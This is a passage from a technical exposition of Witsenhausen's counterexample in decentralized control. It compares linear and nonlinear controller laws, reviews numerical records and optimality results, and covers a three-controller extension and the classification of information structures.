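J(a) = a² + 25(1 − a)² / (25(1 − a)² + 1).

If controller 1 does nothing (a = 0), the cost is 25/26, or 0.9615. If it cancels the whole deviation (a = 1), the cost is 1. If it cancels half the deviation (a = 0.5), the cost is 0.25 + 0.862 = 1.112, which is higher than in either other case.

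To find the minimum, write t for 1 − a, the fraction that controller 1 leaves in place. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives

(1 − t)(t² + 0.04)² = 0.04t,

and this equation factors into

(t² − t + 0.04)(t³ + 0.04t − 0.04) = 0.

The quadratic factor has the roots t = (1 ± √0.84)/2, which are 0.958 and 0.042. Both satisfy t² + 0.04 = t, so the estimation error t²/(t² + 0.04) equals t, and the cost at both is (1 − t)² + t = 1 − t + t² = 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The best linear laws therefore have a = 0.042 and a = 0.958. The cubic factor has one real root, t = 0.303, which corresponds to a = 0.697 and is a local maximum with a cost of 1.18.

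The tie occurs because the standard deviation was set to 5. Canceling has the lower cost when initial deviations are small, and idleness has the lower cost when they are large. Witsenhausen showed that for any k below 1/2, the best linear law jumps from one kind to the other when the standard deviation reaches 1/k, where both have a cost of 1 − k². Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, call this a particularly unfavorable regime for linear laws. The best linear law reduces the cost by only 0.16 percent compared with leaving controller 1 idle. Some papers give the idle cost of 0.9615, or a figure very near it, as the linear optimum, but the difference from 0.96 is too small to matter in what follows.

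### Two levels

Now suppose controller 1 pushes the room to either 5 degrees too warm or 5 degrees too cold, whichever is on the same side of the target as x0. Then x1 = 5 sgn(x0), where sgn is the sign function, so u1 = 5 sgn(x0) − x0. If the room starts 8 degrees too warm, controller 1 cools it by 3. If the room starts 3 degrees too warm, controller 1 heats it by 2, away from the target.

After the detour, controller 2's reading y is 5 or −5 plus noise with standard deviation 1, so the sign of y gives the wrong level less than once in three million times. Controller 2 then removes the whole deviation without penalty. The exact best reply is u2 = 5 tanh(5y), a slightly smoothed step between −5 and 5.

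Controller 1's effort depends on the average size of x0, which for this Gaussian is 5√(2/π), or 3.989. Hence

E[u1²] = 25 − 10 × 3.989 + 25 = 10.106,

and multiplying by 0.04 gives 0.4042. The final error adds only 0.00002, according to the stage-by-stage costs in Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. The nonlinear law costs less than half as much as the best linear one.

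A level of 5 is higher than necessary. For a general level h, the effort is 0.04(h² − 7.979h + 25), which is smallest at h = 3.989. Zhu and Başar use h = 4 for a proof that needs no numerical integration. The effort is then less than 0.3634. Controller 2 chooses 4 or −4 by the sign of y, so it errs only if the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction. This has a probability of at most ½e⁻⁸. An error leaves the room 8 degrees off, so the expected squared error is at most 32e⁻⁸, which is less than 0.0108, and the total cost is less than 0.3742. With the best decoder and a level of about 4.05, the cost is about 0.3648.

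| Controller 1's law | Effort | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel everything, x1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing, x1 = x0 | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Linear, a = 0.042 | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.96 |
| Linear, a = 0.958 | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.96 |
| Two levels, ±5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two levels, ±3.989 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |

Witsenhausen's original proof let k approach zero, with a standard deviation of 1/k for x0 and the two levels set one standard deviation from the target. In that limit, the two-level law has a cost of 2(1 − √(2/π)), about 0.4042, while the best linear cost approaches 1. Witsenhausen already called this design far from optimal, and later numerical searches found laws with more levels and a cost of about 0.167 in the benchmark case.

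The gains are similar at other parameter values. Başar takes k² = 0.1 and a variance of 10 for x0, where the best linear pair has a cost of 0.90. If controller 1 keeps the slope of its linear law but shifts x1 by +2 for positive x0 and by −2 for negative x0, the cost falls to 0.52. With k² = 0.01 and a variance of 80, a shift of ±5 lowers the cost from 0.79 to 0.33.

### Why a linear law wastes effort

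A linear law can shrink or stretch the distribution of x1 but always leaves it Gaussian. The estimation error is then P/(P + 1), where P is the variance of x1, so it is small only if P is small. To make it small, controller 1 has to remove nearly all of the deviation, which adds about 1 to the objective. A two-level law changes the shape of the distribution. With levels of ±5, x1 has a variance of 25, the same as if controller 1 had done nothing, but the estimation error drops from 0.96 to 0.00002.

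Witsenhausen expressed the effect of shape through the Fisher information of y. If p is the probability density of y, the Fisher information is

I = ∫ p′(y)² / p(y) dy,

which is large when the density rises and falls steeply. Controller 2's smallest possible error is 1 − I. For Gaussian x1 the density of y is a single hump of variance P + 1, so I = 1/(P + 1), in agreement with the formula above. Two well-separated humps, each as narrow as the noise allows, bring I close to 1. The designer must trade this information against the effort of producing it.

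Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, separate the two parts of the cost by letting the designer choose the distribution of x1 directly. Controller 1's effort is then k² times the squared Wasserstein distance between the distributions of x0 and x1, which is the smallest mean squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The remaining cost is the error in estimating x1 from y. Under the two-level law, controller 1 turns a broad bell curve into two spikes, and most of the probability moves only a short distance.

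The same freedom makes the problem non-convex and therefore hard to optimize. A function is convex if its value at an average of two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Convexity fails even among linear laws. The law that cancels half is midway between canceling everything and doing nothing, but its cost of 1.112 exceeds the average of their costs, 0.981.

The estimation error is far from convex in controller 1's law, as a family of staircase laws shows. Each staircase has levels 10 degrees apart. One moves x0 to the nearest multiple of 10, another to the nearest of …, −7, 3, 13, …, and so on for every possible offset. Controller 2 rounds y to the nearest level and errs only when the noise exceeds 5 degrees in size, so every staircase has a mean squared error below 0.0001. Across all offsets, the staircases move a given x0 up and down equally often and equally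 far, so their average is the law x1 = x0, under which controller 1 does nothing. If the error were convex, this law would also have an error below 0.0001, but its error is 0.9615.

The staircases also show that the advantage of nonlinear laws over linear ones has no upper limit. Averaged over offsets, the squared distance from x0 to the nearest level is 100/12, or 8.33, whatever the variance of x0. The average effort in the benchmark case is therefore 0.333, so at least one staircase has a lower cost than every two-level law. With k = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 100, the best linear pair has a cost of 0.9999, while some staircase has a cost below 0.001. As k falls further, the designer can widen the steps slowly and drive both the effort and the error toward zero. The cost of a two-level law cannot approach zero in this way, because its effort is at least 0.363 as long as the standard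 deviation is 1/k. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) credits the general result to Mitter and Sahai, who showed in 1999 that laws based on quantization (rounding to a set of levels) can beat the best linear law by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Linear laws as a trap

A designer who starts with a linear pair and improves one controller at a time never finds any of this, because, as in the two-room house, the best reply of any kind to a linear law is linear. Suppose controller 2 uses u2 = b y. Since x2 = (1 − b)x1 − bv, controller 1's expected cost after seeing x0 is

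0.04u1² + (1 − b)²(x0 + u1)² + b².

This is an ordinary quadratic in u1, and its minimum is at

u1 = −(1 − b)² / (0.04 + (1 − b)²) · x0,

which is linear in x0. Controller 2's best reply to a linear law is P/(P + 1) · y, which is linear too.

If controller 1 starts idle, controller 2's best gain is b = 0.9615, and controller 1's best reply is to cancel a fraction 0.0357 of the deviation. As the controllers keep adjusting in turn, controller 1's fraction rises to 0.0408 and then approaches 0.042, where the cost is 0.96. Any initial fraction below 0.697 leads to this same law, while any between 0.697 and 1 leads to the other optimum, at a fraction of 0.958.

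At exactly 0.697, neither controller changes its strategy, because a = 0.697 for controller 1 and b = 0.697 for controller 2 are also best replies to each other. Like the poorer conventions in the lamp example, this pair is person-by-person optimal, even though its cost of 1.18 is higher than if controller 1 did nothing.

Witsenhausen concluded from the linear replies that the best linear pair is optimal among all pairs in which *at least one* law is linear, so a designer who makes only one controller nonlinear gains nothing. The two-level law shows why. Heating a room that is already too warm makes sense only if controller 2 treats any reading near 5 as exactly 5, and that rule is good only if controller 1 has collected the temperatures there. He also found that the best linear law satisfies the formal first-order condition for an optimum over all laws, so a gradient method started exactly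 there would not move. His computer experiments suggested that the problem has many such stationary points, possibly infinitely many.

Alternating improvement can still work from a different starting point. Kron and colleagues restrict x1 to a fine grid of values, so controller 1's law is never exactly linear. They begin with k = 3, where controller 1 needs to do almost nothing, and lower k in stages to 0.2, starting each stage from the previous solution. Steps appeared in controller 1's law once k fell to between 0.4 and 0.6. Each update lowers the cost, so the procedure must converge, but possibly to a law that is only locally optimal. Different random samples of x0 led to solutions with different numbers of steps.

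### Changing the cost

Linear laws fail in Witsenhausen's problem partly because of the form of the cost. In terms of the actions, the final error is (x0 + u1 − u2)², which contains the product −2u1u2. Bansal and Başar proved in 1987 that if a quadratic cost contains no product of the two decisions, a linear pair is optimal under the same linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and information structure, even though controller 2 still lacks controller 1's information.

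Their standard example is a communication problem. Controller 1 sees x0 and sends a signal x1, controller 2 receives y = x1 + v, and the cost is k²E[x1²] + E[(x0 − u2)²]. Only the cost differs from Witsenhausen's problem. The first term penalizes the strength of controller 1's signal instead of the size of its correction, and the second penalizes controller 2's error in estimating x0 instead of x1. Başar's proof compares two quantities from information theory. The symbol α denotes E[x1²], and β denotes controller 2's mean squared error.

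1. A channel with noise variance 1 can carry at most ½ log(1 + α) units of information when the signal has mean square α.
2. Describing a Gaussian variable of variance 25 with a mean squared error of β takes at least ½ log(25/β) units.
3. Controller 2 cannot know more about x0 than the channel carried. Hence ½ log(25/β) ≤ ½ log(1 + α), and so β ≥ 25/(1 + α).

A linear signal of the same strength achieves this bound, so no nonlinear law does better for any α. The designer only has to choose the best α.

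The two-level signal x1 = 5 sgn(x0) has an α of 25, the same as the linear signal x1 = x0. Controller 2 can estimate x0 from the linear signal with an error of 0.96. The two-level signal reveals only the sign of x0, so the error is at least 25(1 − 2/π), or 9.08. The same two-level signal is nearly perfect in Witsenhausen's problem, because controller 2 has to estimate x1 rather than x0, and controller 1 decides which values x1 can take.

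When the cost contains a product term, nonlinear laws can outperform linear ones, but they do not always do so. Linear laws are optimal in Witsenhausen's own problem for some other values of k and the standard deviation, and Lu and Li found the exact boundary. Başar gives another exception by reversing controller 1's goal. The information and the product term stay the same, but the effort term changes sign, and controller 1 now tries to maximize the total while controller 2 still tries to minimize it. This zero-sum game has a unique solution, which is linear. Başar remarks that the conflict makes the problem in some sense easier. A solution of such a game only has to be a pair of mutual best replies, which can be linear, whereas a team needs the best of all such pairs.

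Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, keeps the shared goal and replaces the average with a worst case. The designer now minimizes the largest possible value of the ratio

(k²u1² + x2²) / ((x0/5)² + v²)

over all values of x0 and v that are not both zero. The numerator is the cost of one particular run, and the denominator measures the size of the disturbances behind it. Linear laws are optimal under this criterion for every choice of the constants.

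The core of the proof takes only a few lines. Take any pair of laws, and suppose that controller 1 answers x0 = 1 with u1 = −a, so that x1 = 1 − a. Let the noise be v = −(1 − a). Controller 2 then reads y = 0. It must do nothing at y = 0, since otherwise tiny disturbances could produce a sizable error and the ratio would have no upper limit. So x2 = 1 − a, and the ratio is

(0.04a² + (1 − a)²) / (0.04 + (1 − a)²).

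This ratio is at least 0.819 for every a, and it equals 0.819 at a = 0.819. The linear pair u1 = −0.819x0 and u2 = 0.819y keeps the ratio at or below 0.819 for every disturbance, so no other pair can guarantee a lower ratio.

The two-level law fails this test. If x0 is 0.01 and there is no noise, controller 1 still heats the room by almost 5 degrees, and the ratio is about 249,000. The law's advantage under the original cost depends on averaging over x0, since a Gaussian x0 with a standard deviation of 5 is rarely so close to zero.

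However, linear laws are not always optimal under worst-case criteria. *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* (Rotkowitz, 2008) cites an example by Stoorvogel in which the criterion is the highest peak that bounded disturbances can cause. A nonlinear law outperforms every linear one in this example, even though a single controller has all the information.

### The missing reading

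Neither controller has earlier observations of its own to use. The relevant history is controller 1's reading x0, which a single controller with perfect recall would still have at the second step. Giving x0 to controller 2 would make the information structure partially nested, which makes linear laws optimal, and would lower the cost to zero.

An approximate record of x0 can help less than the two-level law does. Suppose controller 1 does nothing and controller 2 receives, in addition to y, a separate reading of x0 with an independent Gaussian error of variance s. The cost is then controller 2's expected squared error, 1/(1/25 + 1 + 1/s). With s = 0.01, a standard error of a tenth of a degree, the cost is 0.01. With s = 1, the same accuracy as controller 2's own thermometer, the cost is 0.49, which is higher than the two-level law's cost of 0.365 without any extra reading.

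## What is known about the counterexample's optimal solution

Nobody has found the optimal pair of laws for the benchmark case, with k = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair exists and that x1 never decreases as x0 increases. Since then, researchers have lowered the best known cost from 0.404 to 0.1669 and derived properties that every optimal law must have. In October 2026, two of these researchers determined exactly when linear laws are optimal.

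### The numerical search

Controller 2's best reply is always the conditional mean of x1 given its reading, so only controller 1's law has to be found. That law is usually a staircase symmetric about zero, and researchers count only the steps on the positive side. A law with 4 steps therefore has 8 levels, and a law with 3.5 steps has 7 because the step that straddles zero counts as half.

Deng and Ho (1999) used ordinal optimization, which ranks many candidate designs by rough estimates of their cost. Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli (2001) represented the control laws by neural networks with one hidden layer, and their method was the first to produce steps that slope slightly upward. Lee, Lau and Ho (2001) searched over staircases directly, and Li, Marden and Shamma (2009) converted the problem into a game that a learning procedure can solve. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's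 Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) reports the lowest cost in the table.

| Year | Found by | Method | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Witsenhausen | two levels at ±5 | 1, flat | 0.404253 |
| 1987 | Bansal and Başar | two levels at ±3.989 | 1, flat | 0.365015 |
| 1999 | Deng and Ho | ordinal optimization | 2, flat | 0.1926 |
| 2001 | Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli | neural networks | 2.5, sloped | 0.1701 |
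| 2001 | Lee, Lau and Ho | hierarchical search | 3.5, sloped | 0.1673132 |
| 2009 | Li, Marden and Shamma | learning in a game | 3.5, sloped | 0.1670790 |
| 2012 | Kron and colleagues | alternating improvement | 4, sloped | 0.16692462 |
| 2014 | Mehmetoglu and colleagues | deterministic annealing | 5, sloped | 0.16692291 |

(Deng and Ho's cost also appears in the literature as 0.190.)

Deterministic annealing starts with a law made of several straight pieces and assigns each x0 to them at random, with a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. At a high temperature, all the pieces coincide. As the temperature falls, pieces split in two at certain critical values, and each split adds a step to the law. At zero temperature, every x0 belongs to one piece. Gradual cooling helps the search avoid poor local minima, but it does not guarantee the best law.

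The final costs were 0.16694471 with three steps, 0.16692319 with four and 0.16692291 with five. The fifth step lowers the cost by less than 0.000001 because controller 1 hardly ever uses it. The steps are about 6.7 degrees wide, so the fifth begins near 27 degrees, and x0 is that far from zero less than once in ten million times. The number of steps in the best known law is therefore weak evidence of how many the optimal law has.

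The record may be slightly lower than 0.16692291. According to Wikipedia's article on the counterexample, a 2017 local search by Tseng and Tang produced the best known numerical results for several parameter choices, including the benchmark. Two recent calculations did not improve on the 2014 cost. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports 0.1712 for a law with seven levels. Lu and Li reached 0.17356729 in 2026, though they were testing a theorem rather than trying to beat the record.

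### Why several sloped steps beat two flat ones

Additional levels shorten the distance that controller 1 has to move the room. In Bansal and Başar's two-level law, the effort adds 0.363 to the cost and the final error adds 0.002. In Lee, Lau and Ho's law, the effort adds only 0.132, but the error adds 0.035 because neighboring levels are closer together and controller 2 sometimes confuses them. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) lists Lee, Lau and Ho's levels as 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9.

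The slopes come from a smaller economy. Suppose controller 2 answers every reading near a level m with exactly m. If x0 is d degrees from m, controller 1 could move the room all the way to m, but it could also stop e degrees short. Its cost would then be

0.04(d − e)² + e²,

which is smallest at e = 0.04d/1.04, or about 0.038d. The last bit of movement costs more in effort than it saves in error. The best x1 therefore rises by about 0.038 degrees for each degree of x0, and the cost within the step falls from 0.04d² to 0.04d²/1.04, a saving of about 4 percent. With seven flat levels in the positions above, the effort is about 0.142, so the slopes save roughly 0.005. Sloping also brings the ends of neighboring steps a little closer together, which takes back part of the gain.

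McEneaney, Han and Liu, in *An Optimization Approach to the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2011), describe the same tension in terms of the distribution of x1. Minimizing effort alone would leave x1 equal to x0. Minimizing the estimation error would concentrate the distribution on separate points, although their argument for this relies on a technical assumption they did not prove. Their numerical solutions were nearly linear for some parameters, staircases for others, and mixtures of the two in between.

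### Choosing the distribution of x1

Further results follow from letting the designer choose the distribution of x1 directly, as Wu and Verdú do. If P is the distribution of x0 and Q that of x1, the optimal cost is

minimum over Q of { k² W²(P, Q) + mmse(Q) },

where W is the Wasserstein distance and mmse(Q) is controller 2's smallest possible mean squared error. Controller 1's law then follows from Q by matching percentiles. If x0 is at the 90th percentile of P, controller 1 moves it to the 90th percentile of Q. Any other assignment would make some movements cross, which wastes effort. Moving 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, for example, takes a total squared distance of 10, while moving 1 to 3 and 2 to 4 takes 8.

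In this form, the non-convexity comes from the estimation term, which is concave in Q, while the transport term is convex. To see why the estimation term is concave, suppose a coin flip decides whether x1 is drawn from Q₁ or Q₂. Controller 2's error is then at least the average of its errors for the two distributions, because knowing the result of the flip cannot increase its error. The sum of a convex term and a concave term can have many local minima.

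The reformulation also shows that, among all distributions with a given variance, a Gaussian takes controller 1 the least effort to reach but is the hardest for controller 2 to estimate. Linear laws always produce a Gaussian, so they always use the least effort for a given variance.

The structure of the optimal law follows from controller 1's side of the problem. Let R(x1) be the expected squared error that controller 2 will make if the room is at x1. After seeing x0, controller 1 minimizes k²(x1 − x0)² + R(x1), and setting the derivative to zero gives

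x0 = x1 + R′(x1)/(2k²).

The right-hand side is a function of x1 alone. It is also analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, because the Gaussian noise in the reading smooths R. Wu and Verdú draw several conclusions for a Gaussian x0:

- Two different values of x0 never lead to the same x1, so the optimal law is strictly increasing and has no flat steps.
- The optimal law does not consist of straight pieces with different slopes. An analytic function that is linear on any interval is linear everywhere, so one straight piece would make the entire formula for x0 linear.
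- The optimal x1 has no upper or lower limit, and its distribution has a density.

The law may still jump, since some values of x1 may never occur. These conclusions rule out every entry in the table as an exact optimum, including the record law, whose steps are exactly straight. They also disprove a conjecture, based on the numerical searches, that some law made of straight pieces is optimal.

*Local optimality* is the weaker property that no small change to the law lowers the cost. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) proves it for staircases whose steps are almost, but not exactly, straight. This result supports the shape that the searches found, but a very different law could still be better.

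Le Treust and Oechtering (2021) reach the opposite conclusion about the density in *Continuous Random Variable Estimation is not Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, but from a false premise. They state that linear laws are optimal among all laws for which x1 has a density, and infer that the optimal x1 has none. The law x1 = 4 sgn(x0) + 0.001x0, a small change to the two-level law, gives x1 a density and has a cost below 0.38 in the benchmark case, while the best linear cost is 0.96.

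### How far the best known laws may be from the optimum

The searches produce upper bounds on the optimal cost. Showing that a law is close to optimal also requires a lower bound, a cost that no pair of laws can go below. Witsenhausen obtained an early one by giving controller 2 the size of x0 but not its sign, since extra information cannot raise the optimal cost. For each size a, the initial deviation is then either a or −a with equal probability, a two-point problem that Witsenhausen had solved exactly. Averaging its cost over a gives the bound, which Wu and Verdú extend and derive from the fact that the optimal cost is concave in P.

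Witsenhausen's bound is weak in the benchmark case. For a given a, controller 1 could move both possible states nearly to zero, at a total cost of about 0.038a², or push them to ±4, at a cost of about 0.04(4 − a)² plus an error of 0.0016. Choosing the lower-cost option for each a below 4, and leaving the states unchanged for larger a, gives an average cost below 0.035. The lower bound can be no higher than this average, so it is only about a fifth of the record cost.

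In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010), Grover, Park and Sahai obtained a guarantee that covers all values of k and the standard deviation. They studied a version in which controller 1 sees m independent deviations and adjusts all of them, controller 2 receives m noisy readings, and the cost is averaged over the m deviations. Witsenhausen's problem is the case m = 1.

Their strategies use a lattice, a regular grid of points in m dimensions. Controller 1 moves its list to a nearby grid point, and controller 2 identifies that point from the readings. For m = 1, this is a staircase with evenly spaced levels. In a good lattice, every list is close to a grid point, which limits the effort, but the points are far enough apart for controller 2 to distinguish them. Lattices can be compared by taking the greatest distance from any location to its nearest grid point and dividing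 it by half the spacing between neighboring points. A smaller ratio is better, and in two dimensions it is 1.15 for a hexagonal grid and 1.41 for a square one.

The matching lower bound adapts "sphere packing", an argument from information theory that limits how reliably any code can work over a noisy channel when the message has a fixed length. Grover and colleagues used this bound to prove that lattice strategies stay within a constant factor of the optimal cost for all parameters. Numerical calculations show that this factor is at most 8 in the scalar case. The cost of linear laws, by contrast, can exceed the optimum by any factor. For very long lists, researchers know the optimal cost to within a factor of 1.3.

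The factor of 8 helps a designer avoid a disastrous choice, but it can't show whether the sixth decimal place in the table is close to its final value. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that the counterexample meets the conditions under which the costs of the best laws for finite models converge to the optimal cost as the grid becomes finer. But to use this convergence in practice, a designer would have to solve each finite model to optimality, and the discrete version of the problem is itself computationally hard.

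### When linear laws are optimal

Wu and Verdú had shown that linear laws are suboptimal for any k below 0.564 if the standard deviation of x0 is large enough. They left open whether linear laws are suboptimal for all parameters. Lu and Li answered the question completely in October 2026. Their theorem covers every k > 0 and every standard deviation s of x0, with measurement noise of variance 1:

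- If s is at most 1/2, linear laws are optimal for every k.
- If s is above 1/2, let q be the one number between 0 and 1 that solves s²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. Linear laws are optimal exactly when k ≥ (2 − q)√(1 − q²).

In the linear region the optimal pair is unique, apart from changes that have probability zero. Controller 1 sets x1 = αx0, and controller 2 multiplies its reading by α²s²/(1 + α²s²). The number α is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

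k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²s²)².

For s = 1, the equation for q becomes 2q + 3q² − q⁴ = 1, which gives q = 0.337 and a threshold of 1.57. With k = 2, linear laws are therefore optimal. Solving for α gives 0.933, so controller 1 removes about 7 percent of the deviation. The cost is 0.483, compared with 0.5 if controller 1 does nothing.

For s = 5, q is 0.0194 and the threshold is 1.98, far above the benchmark's k of 0.2. The threshold rises toward 2 as s increases but never reaches it, so linear laws are optimal for every s once k is at least 2. Then controller 1's squared effort has at least four times the weight of the squared final error, and signaling through large movements is no longer worthwhile.

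#### Ruling out a steady slope

One half of the proof shows that below the threshold, no optimal law can have x1/x0 approach a constant α for large deviations. If one did, a large deviation x0 would add about k²(1 − α)x0² to the cost, counting both effort and error. For a very distant point T, both laws can then be changed so that controller 1 moves every x0 above T to the single point cT, and controller 2 answers any reading near cT with exactly cT.

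Nearly all deviations above T are only slightly above it, so each now costs about k²(c − 1)²T². This is an improvement if (c − 1)² < 1 − α. The change does harm when a smaller deviation happens to produce a reading near cT, since controller 2 will misinterpret it. These accidents become negligible compared with the deviations above T if c² > α² + 1/s². Whenever some c of at least 1 meets both conditions, the original law was not optimal. A law with a limiting slope α can therefore be optimal only if

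√(α² + 1/s²) ≥ 1 + √(1 − α).

In the benchmark case, the linear law that leaves 95.8 percent of the deviation in place fails this test, because the left side is 0.979 and the right side is 1.204. With c = 1.1, for instance, the cost of a deviation just above T falls from 0.0017T² to 0.0004T². The overall reduction in cost is tiny because deviations that large are so rare.

#### Ruling out a better nonlinear law

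The other half shows that linear laws are optimal whenever the condition holds. Let G be the Gaussian distribution of x1 under the linear law, with variance v = α²s². Lu and Li prove that changing G to any other distribution Q changes the cost by exactly

(k² + 1/(1 + v)²) W²(Q, G) − I(Q).

The first term is the penalty for moving away from the Gaussian. I(Q) is the improvement that controller 2 gets from the best nonlinear estimate of x1 compared with the linear estimate it used before. Measurement noise blurs the difference between Q and G, and this limits the improvement:

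I(Q) ≤ (1 + √(v/(1 + v)))² W²(Q, G).

No Q lowers the cost if the coefficient of W² in the penalty is at least as large as the one in this bound. For s = 1 and k = 2, the two coefficients are 4.29 and 2.83, so linear laws are optimal. For the benchmark law above, they are 0.042 and 3.92, so the argument does not apply. This condition is algebraically equivalent to the condition on α from the other half of the proof, which is why the boundary is exact.

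Lu and Li also searched numerically at 192 combinations of k and s. They found laws better than the best linear one at 39 of the 106 points below the boundary, and at none of the 86 points above it. A better law also exists at the other 67 points below the boundary, but they did not find it, possibly because the gain is confined to very rare deviations. This may also be why Kron and colleagues saw steps only at k of about 0.6 or less, although for s = 5 the optimal law is nonlinear for every k below 1.98.

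#### What "not tame" means

Below the threshold, the ratio x1/x0 in an optimal law keeps oscillating between a lower and a higher value as x0 goes to positive or negative infinity. A law with any finite number of sloped steps ends in a straight piece, on which the ratio converges, so no such law can be exactly optimal.

Lu and Li express this in terms of tame geometry, which studies functions that don't oscillate endlessly. A function is *tame* if it belongs to a system of functions and sets in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, roots, exponentials, logarithms and finite combinations of them are tame. The sine function on the whole line is not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. A tame function must eventually rise, fall or stay constant, so if it is bounded, it approaches a limit. The optimal ratio x1/x0 is bounded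 but has no limit, so the optimal law is not tame.

The theorem rules out a very wide class of exact formulas. It also rules out an exact solution by any neural network with finitely many weights and standard activation functions such as the sigmoid, because such a network computes a tame function. A formula involving sines or an infinite series remains possible. A staircase function, which is tame, can still come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost if it has enough small flat pieces. Lu and Li conjecture that the optimal law's complexity will make it hard to construct exactly or to prove matching bounds on its cost. If so, numerical approximation may remain the practical approach.

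### Three controllers in a row

Zhu and Başar extended the problem in November 2026 to longer chains of controllers. In the three-controller version, controller 1 sees x0 exactly and adjusts it. Controller 2 gets a noisy reading of the result and makes its own adjustment. Controller 3 gets a noisy reading of the new state and tries to bring that state to zero. No controller learns what the others observed. The cost includes the first two controllers' efforts and the final squared error. Controller 2 must therefore interpret one signal and send another with the same action.

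Zhu and Başar restrict the first two controllers to linear laws, in which controller 1 cancels a fraction a of x0 and controller 2 subtracts b times its reading. All states then remain Gaussian, and controller 3's best response is linear. The variance of the current state is all that later controllers need from the past, so choosing the best gains becomes an ordinary dynamic program with that variance as its state.

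They used the benchmark values, with k = 0.2 for both efforts, a variance of 25 for x0 and a variance of 1 for each noise. A search from 121 starting points found three local minima:

| Linear strategy | a | b | Effort of controller 1 | Effort of controller 2 | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.2416 | 0.1680 | 0.4915 | 0.9011 |
| Cancel | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9088 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 0.9581 |
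| Defer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.0023 | 0.9533 | 0.9581 |

"Cancel" and "defer" resemble the two linear laws that perform equally well in the two-stage problem. "Relay" has no counterpart there because it divides the work between the first two controllers.

The best strategy changes abruptly as the initial variance increases. Canceling is best below about 21.88, relaying between 21.88 and 28.21, and deferring above that. At each boundary, two strategies perform equally well but have very different gains. At 28.21, a tiny increase in variance changes the best plan from substantial action by both controllers to almost none. A designer who tracks one local minimum as the variance slowly changes would keep using it after another had become better.

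The relay strategy is also fragile. It is no longer the best of the three if the variance of the noise in controller 2's reading doubles, which brings its objective value to 0.9986. The same happens if the squared state after controller 1's move is penalized with a weight of only about 0.0106, compared with a weight of 1 on the final error. Zhu and Başar prove that, for very large initial variances, the best linear strategy for a chain of any fixed length has essentially the same objective value as leaving every controller but the last idle.

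These switches concern only linear laws, which are far from optimal here too. Controller 1 can use the best known staircase from the two-stage problem while controller 2 does nothing. Controller 3 then faces the same estimation problem that controller 2 faced in the two-stage version, and the total cost is 0.1669. An active controller 2 might lower the cost further, perhaps by rounding the state again before passing it on, but determining this is a separate optimization problem with one more unknown function.

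## Information structures that keep linear control solvable

Lu and Li's boundary depends on the parameter values in Witsenhausen's problem. Other theorems guarantee that linear control laws are optimal for any parameter values, as long as the right controllers share the necessary information. The first of these theorems dates from 1962, six years before Witsenhausen's counterexample.

### Who affects whom, and who knows what

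Witsenhausen's *intrinsic model* treats every action as if a separate controller took it. A heating unit that acts 24 times a day becomes 24 controllers, and its memory becomes information that earlier controllers pass to later ones.

Picture three controllers as points 1, 2 and 3 on a sheet of paper, numbered in the order in which they act. A solid arrow from one point to a later one means that the first controller's action can affect what the later one observes. A dashed arrow means that the later controller knows everything the earlier one knew. A team is *static* if the diagram has no solid arrows and *dynamic* if it has at least one. The usual classification, as Mahajan, Martins and colleagues set it out in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, then looks like this:

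| Information structure | Solid arrows (effects) | Dashed arrows (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | none | any number |
| Classical | any number | all three: 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3 |
| Partially nested | any number | one beside every solid arrow |
| Nonclassical | at least one | missing beside some solid arrow |

Suppose the only solid arrow runs from 1 to 3. If controller 3 also receives controller 1's observations, the structure is partially nested, because controller 2's actions don't affect what controller 3 observes. It isn't classical, because controller 3 doesn't know what controller 2 observed. If controller 3 loses controller 1's observations, the structure becomes nonclassical. Static and classical structures are also partially nested.

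### Radner's theorem for static teams

In 1962 Roy Radner solved the static case. Each controller i observes yᵢ = Cᵢx + vᵢ, where x and the errors vᵢ are Gaussian with mean zero. The cost is quadratic in x and the actions, and strictly convex in the actions. The optimal joint policy is then unique and linear, so each controller multiplies its observations by a fixed matrix. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) gives a short proof for this Gaussian setting.

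The main step is to show that the expected cost is convex in the joint policy. Averaging two joint policies gives a third, in which each controller's action is the average of its actions under the first two. In a static team, the observations are the same under all three policies. For any draw of x and the errors, the averaged policy therefore produces the average of the two sets of actions, and its cost is at most the average of the two costs. Taking expectations preserves the inequality.

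Convexity makes person-by-person optimality sufficient. Let γ be a joint policy that no controller can improve alone, and let γ′ be any other. Move every controller a fraction θ of the way from γ to γ′. The expected cost is a convex function of θ, and its slope at θ = 0 is a sum with one term for each controller,

Σᵢ E[ ∂c/∂uᵢ · (γ′ᵢ(yᵢ) − γᵢ(yᵢ)) ].

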